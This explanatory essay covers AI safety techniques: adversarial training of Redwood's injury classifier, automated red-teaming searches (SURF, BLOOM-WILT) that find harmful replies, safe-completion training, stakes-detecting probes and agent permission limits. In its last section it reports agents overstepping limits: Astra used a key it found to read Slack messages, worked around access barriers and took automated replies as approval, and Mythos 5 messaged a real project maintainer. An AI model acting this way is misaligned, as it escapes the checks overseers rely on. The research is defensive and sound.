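Developers can't write examples for a situation that hasn't occurred to them. They could search for such situations the way an attacker searches for jailbreaks, as Redwood Research hoped to do with its injury classifier. The system had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, in which nobody was injured. A small classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the chance that each proposed sentence contained an injury, and the system discarded any sentence with an estimate above about 0.2%.

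That strict threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but quality barely fell because the generator could always write another. In direct comparisons, people preferred the filtered version about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

Ziegler and colleagues then trained the classifier on three rounds of attacks. Contractors wrote the first round by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased those examples for the second. For the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers measured, before and after this training, how long contractors needed to find a failure.

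| | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (95% interval 16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Attacks took about twice as long, but each version made only two or three misses on ordinary stories, which is too few to show whether accidents became rarer.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* is more critical of the results than the original paper. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, but they still found failures by random sampling. In about 40 minutes, they also found a continuation in which a man dies, though the trained classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

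When the team moved the threshold to 50%, the classifier let through more than 99% of a set of tool-assisted attacks. It had evidently learned little from such attacks, and much of the protection probably came from the strict threshold. Redwood Research also suspects that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks, which would slow down the contractors without protecting ordinary users. Most of the contractors' attacks were borderline cases, so the training data contained few of the worst failures. The team regretted the positive tone of its first announcement, but it didn't think the project proved that the approach fails, because better choices in training might have changed the result.

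Later searches look for inputs that an ordinary person might send. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF, which starts with a written description of a failure and a large list of features a message can have, such as being in Russian or being about cars. It chooses up to five features at random, has one model write a message with all of them, and has another score the reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Features that appear in high-scoring attempts become more likely to be chosen in the next round.

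One of the failures they searched for was focusing on a task while ignoring the user's distress or other needs. Of the 75 messages that the search returned for each model, 91% produced this failure in Claude Sonnet 4.5, 88% in Gemini 3, 63% in GPT-5.1 and 39% in Claude Opus 4.5. In one message, a user with severe cancer, a young son and heavy debts asked which choice would be more humane. Gemini worked through the abstract principles the user had listed and concluded that some of them favoured leaving the cancer untreated.

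Those percentages describe messages chosen because they cause failures, so they aren't failure rates in ordinary use. But the failures persisted when Murray and colleagues reworded 45 of the messages from each search 20 times each and drew 100 replies to each version. In most of the searches, the models still failed tens of percent of the time on average, and rewording lowered the rate only slightly. A test set of typical questions could easily miss these stable weaknesses.

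*BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) searches whole conversations for unwanted behaviour. One model plays the user over three turns and revises its approach after seeing which earlier conversations went badly. The method also tilts the tested model's choice of words towards the unwanted behaviour, but excludes words that would be too unlikely without the tilt. It found stronger examples than the untilted search in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour. When both methods had the same computing time, a judge's average score for how strongly Qwen3.5-4B encouraged self-harm rose from 51% without the tilt to 100% with it.

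Because of the tilting, the 100% figure is weak evidence of how often the model encourages self-harm when nobody interferes. The search provides believable examples that a developer can study or use for training. All four tested models were small, with roughly 3 to 5 billion parameters.

A search that isn't limited to believable messages can produce inputs that are useless for this purpose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a search that drew short strings of mixed-script characters with no clear request. The models often recognised that the text was unreadable and that they should ask what it meant, but kept generating. This is a real defect, but few people in trouble will type such a string.

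Adversarial search can therefore find natural failures if the developer restricts it to natural inputs, but measuring how often those failures occur requires data from real use. Redwood's experience suggests that the developer should also test the retrained model on failures found in some other way, in case it has only learned to recognise the kind of inputs the search produces.

### Training for the safest useful answer

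Refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, then either answer it or decline. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead trained the model to give the most useful answer that stays within the safety rules, a method described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025).

The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores its replies. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

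r = h × s

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might be perfectly helpful but clearly unsafe (h = 1, s = 0), so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. A general explanation that points to a safer way of reaching the user's goal might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, and get 0.6. The helpfulness score also counts support for the user's well-being, so a reply can earn a high reward without doing what the user asked.

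The fairest test compared two models that differed only in their safety training. People who reviewed their replies to 2,000 real prompts, without seeing OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The share of replies rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new model. An automated grader found slightly more failures by the new model on openly malicious requests, though Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less serious.

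The change in severity matters most for rare failures. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of the unsafe replies from OpenAI's older o3 model could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to the training method alone. But the controlled pair also showed a shift towards milder failures, as one would expect from a model trained to leave out the dangerous part.

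None of these tests covered people in crisis, and the main set of about 9,000 prompts dealt with wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. The method should suit a crisis better than refusal training does, because it rewards a reply that withholds the lethal dose and asks whether the person is safe. But it still depends on the grader noticing the danger. If the grader overlooks the widow's bereavement, a reply that only gives the number of tablets could get full marks for both safety and helpfulness.

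*ALTSTEER* (2026) has a more modest aim. It keeps the model's refusals but steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Noticing that the stakes are high

A system can also watch for conversations in which a mistake would have serious consequences and treat them differently. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) detected such conversations with probes, the same kind of low-compute detector that Anthropic uses against misuse. They trained a probe on synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. It needed about a millionth of the computation required to monitor with a separate language model.

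Across six sets of unfamiliar data, including medical notes and mental health conversations, the probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, meaning it had a better than 91% chance of scoring a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation above a randomly chosen low-stakes one. But a service with mostly harmless traffic has to keep its false-alarm rate very low. When the researchers allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language-model monitor caught 55%.

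Real conversations would probably be harder. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o label the data and removed cases with ambiguous stakes, where the models themselves often fail. The probe also mistakenly flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and it gave lower scores to serious requests that were phrased humorously or placed inside a trivial one. The model and its probe could therefore both miss a danger that someone mentions in passing.

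Two results make the probe more useful than the 43% suggests. Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the setting where it would run improved it significantly. A system that combined the probe with a larger monitor, and sent the monitor only the uncertain cases, often matched the monitor's accuracy with a half to a third of the compute.

### When most alarms are false

Even a much better detector runs into the rarity of what it is looking for. Suppose it catches 90% of the ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. By OpenAI's estimate, the first group makes up 0.15% of users. Among a million users, the detector would produce

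1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 correct alarms

998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985 false alarms

so only 1,350 of 11,335 alarms, or about 12%, would be correct. With the probe's 43% detection rate, the figure would be about 6%. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, since it would add only 150 correct alarms. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of users would make 57% of the alarms correct.

The 1% false-alarm rate is per user per week. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 1% of messages, frequent users would set off many more false alarms.

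There are about 7.4 false alarms for each correct one. Responding to an alarm is therefore worthwhile if the benefit to a person at risk is more than 7.4 times the harm to someone who isn't. These benefits and harms are hard to measure, but some responses clearly meet this threshold and others clearly don't.

| Response to an alarm | Effect on someone who was never at risk | Reasonable if 12% of alarms are correct? |
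| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask whether they are safe, or mention a helpline | A moment's awkwardness | Yes |
| Switch to a slower, more careful model | A longer wait | Yes |
| Have a person read the conversation | A stranger reads something private | Only with consent or after a further check |
| Notify a friend or relative | Someone they know is told that they may be suicidal | No |
| Send the police | A frightening and possibly dangerous visit | No |

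The 12% slightly understates how useful the gentle responses are. Many of the false alarms would come from people who are grieving or badly distressed but not suicidal, and a kind question may help them too.

For the harsher responses, the system needs a second check. Suppose a slower monitor reads only the flagged conversations, correctly confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so 86% are now correct. But the two stages together miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, while the first stage alone misses 150. The calculation assumes that the second monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

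### Why blocking is a poor response in a crisis

Blocking is a sensible way to stop a weapon recipe, because the only aim is to keep the text from the attacker, but a person in a suicidal crisis needs help from the reply. Interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside describes suicidal thinking as a kind of tunnel vision. The person mostly wants relief from pain, and the urge may weaken within days or even hours. A reply that keeps them talking or gets them to call someone could help them through that time, while a blocked reply leaves them to cope alone.

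At the rates above, blocking would also cut off more than seven people who weren't suicidal for each one who was. Blocking also can't fix the most common kind of omission. When the assistant told the widow how many heart tablets would be dangerous, part of the failure was the question it didn't ask. A classifier that looks for forbidden content wouldn't flag a number from a reference book.

A classifier that blocks instructions for suicide could still prevent serious harm, since Whiteside says that practical details about methods can feel urgent to someone in this state. It should replace the reply with a better one and leave the conversation open. Redwood's story filter worked similarly. It discarded a suspicious sentence and had another generated, so the reader saw no gap.

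### Slower models, trusted contacts and human reviewers

The mildest form of escalation is to hand the conversation to a more careful model. In its October 2025 account of sensitive conversations, OpenAI said it was moving some of them to safer models. A slower model can reread the earlier messages before it answers, which may help when the danger is implied. But the switch won't happen if the detector misses the danger.

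In May 2026 OpenAI began offering a stronger form, called Trusted Contact. In ChatGPT's settings, an adult user can name another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI notifies the contact only if they agree that the risk may be serious. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews within an hour.

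The notification identifies the user but contains no transcript. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that the contact can learn that the user discussed suicide, so a mistaken notification would be embarrassing at best. Human review makes this step defensible even though the automated alarm is so often wrong.

The feature protects only people who set it up beforehand, and they may be few. NPR (2026) found that ChatGPT didn't mention it to a new user while she was opening an account, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures. It said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, though by then the person is already in trouble. Holly Wilcox, a suicide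 prevention expert, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

Human review can't expand to cover everybody. NPR estimates that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If a million people are 0.15% of users, the detector described above would raise about 7.6 million alarms a week. At five minutes each, reading them would take almost 16,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so other filters must remove nearly all such alarms before a person sees them.

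Monitoring conversations also raises a serious privacy objection. People tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell anyone they know, partly because they assume nobody is listening. If they learn that staff may read what they write, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the model will have less chance to help. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, points out that OpenAI's appeals to privacy are odd given its monitoring of conversations. In August 2025 the company said that reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

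That distinction seems right, because a threatened third party never agreed to the risk, whereas an unexpected police visit can make a suicidal person's situation worse. Trusted Contact also addresses much of the privacy objection, because users choose both the feature and the person. Human review of everyone's flagged conversations is much harder to defend. With 12% of alarms correct, reviewers would read the private conversations of about seven people who weren't at risk to find one who was. McKenzie and colleagues add that a detector for users' vulnerabilities could make it easier to manipulate or surveil people, so a company that builds one should restrict other uses of the results.

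### Limits on what an agent can do

With agents, software outside the model can block an action even when the model tries to take it, a remedy that isn't available in conversation. The harm then no longer depends on p(x). If Astra had been working under an account that couldn't open the running service's settings, it wouldn't have found the key it used to read Slack messages.

Permissions should be as narrow as the task allows. In AISI's hacking challenges, read-only access to a few approved sites would have let the agents download their tools but stopped Mythos 5 from sending anything to the maintainer of a real project. The agent must not be able to change these limits. Astra sometimes worked around warnings and access barriers in OpenAI's staged tests, so a barrier that relies on the agent's cooperation isn't enough.

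Some tasks require dangerous permissions. An agent that tidies up a database has to be able to delete things, but the developer can have it ask a person first. If it asks too often, the person will soon approve requests without reading them, so it helps to ask only about irreversible actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them irreversible, and one of those 100 is a disastrous mistake. Asking only about irreversible actions means the person has to spot one bad request among 100 instead of one among 10,000.

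The answer must also come from a person, because an agent may treat an automated reply as approval, as Astra sometimes did in AISI's simulation. An agent that gets no answer should skip the action and continue with the rest of the task.

Making an action reversible is often easier than supervising it. A database can keep deleted records for 30 days, and an email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes. The agent may make mistakes just as often, but someone has time to notice and undo them.
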